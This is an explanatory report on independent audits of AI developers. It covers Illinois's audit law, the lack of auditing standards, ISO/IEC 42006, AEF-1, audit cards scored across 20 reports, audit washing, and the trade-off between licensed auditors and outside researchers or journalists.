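Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent compliance audit every year. According to the California committee's analysis, which describes the bill as the legislature passed it, the bill applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work.

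The auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. State officials can obtain the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but *Frontier AI Auditing* found no criteria for auditing advanced AI that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed.

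The shortage of auditors may be less serious than the shortage of standards. The law covers few companies, and an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own published plan without measuring every danger its models pose. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that existing organisations and related professions could probably provide broad coverage at its lower levels of assurance, where auditors rely more on what the company tells them, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest levels. New York's hiring law also suggests that firms will offer audits once a law requires them, but that their audits may not be comparable.

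Neither California nor Illinois requires an audit of the hiring pipeline. California regulates some of the people who might audit it, and Illinois requires audits only of companies that develop the most advanced models.

### Standards for auditors and reports

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements, such as competence and impartiality, for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. If a body that met ISO/IEC 42006 had certified the employer, readers would have some assurance that qualified people had examined how the employer manages AI. They would not learn about the ratio of 0.68, because the certificate covers the employer's management system rather than the results of a particular pipeline.

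AEF-1 is a standard for evaluations of advanced AI from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a short structured account of how an audit was done, which could be a separate document or part of the report. Auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations under six headings. The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information under a heading, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The middle column below gives invented entries for an audit of the hiring tool:

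| Heading | Example entry | Average score, 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who audited | Two statisticians, one of whom used to work for the vendor | 0.75 |
| What they audited | The scoring model, without the cut-off or interviews | 1.25 |
| How | Compared the shares of men and women above the median score | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Scores supplied by the vendor, no code or employer records, five days | 0.35 |
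| Integrity | The vendor chose the auditors, paid a fixed fee and could withhold the report | 0.15 |
| Review | A colleague checked the calculations, and readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

With this card, an employer could see why it can learn little about its own hiring from a ratio of 0.92. Real reports disclosed least about the facts needed to judge independence. Seventeen of the 20 contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and 13 had nothing on access or resources. Many were developers' reports on their own models, where the relationship is obvious. But all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes also scored zero for integrity. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not mean the evaluation was biased or badly done.

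An audit card also depends on honest entries, because an auditor could fill in every heading after a superficial examination. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which discusses this danger in audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that a loosely written standard can contribute to "audit washing" by lending credibility to audits that appear to comply but do not achieve what the standard's creators wanted. Someone therefore has to inspect a sample of audits, including the underlying evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight body, like the one for financial auditors, that could revoke accreditation.

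### A few licensed insiders or many outsiders

Several proposals would give a limited group of approved auditors deep access. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have a national centre license verification organisations and require large AI developers to hire one twice a year. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. Supporters argue that companies will not show model weights or personnel records to just anyone, and that a licence gives the auditor something to lose. An approved auditor of the hiring pipeline could examine the employer's logs and find the stage where women drop out.

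A small group of approved auditors could also become too close to the companies it examines, because it would depend on them for access and perhaps fees, and its members might hope to work for them. Raji and colleagues argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to third-party oversight, and that contracts can let companies conceal unwelcome findings. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital. These auditors choose their own questions and can publish without a client's permission, but they often cannot locate a fault inside a pipeline. They also need protection from retaliation and legal threats.

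The Dutch student grant case suggests that licensed audits and journalists' investigations work best together. DUO commissioned its audit only after journalists had reported the pattern, so without them licensed auditors might never have been asked to examine it. The journalists could not have traced the disparity through each stage.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends both, pairing its accreditation scheme with legal protection for good-faith safety research. California's registration requirement could make outside work harder if officials interpret it broadly. A researcher who tests a public website is probably not auditing a company's "internal controls", but a journalist might be if they use leaked documents to check whether a company has the controls required by state law. AB 1405 does not explicitly exempt research or journalism. The Government Operations Agency could use its power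 to adopt regulations to clarify whether such work is covered before the ban on unregistered audits begins in 2029.
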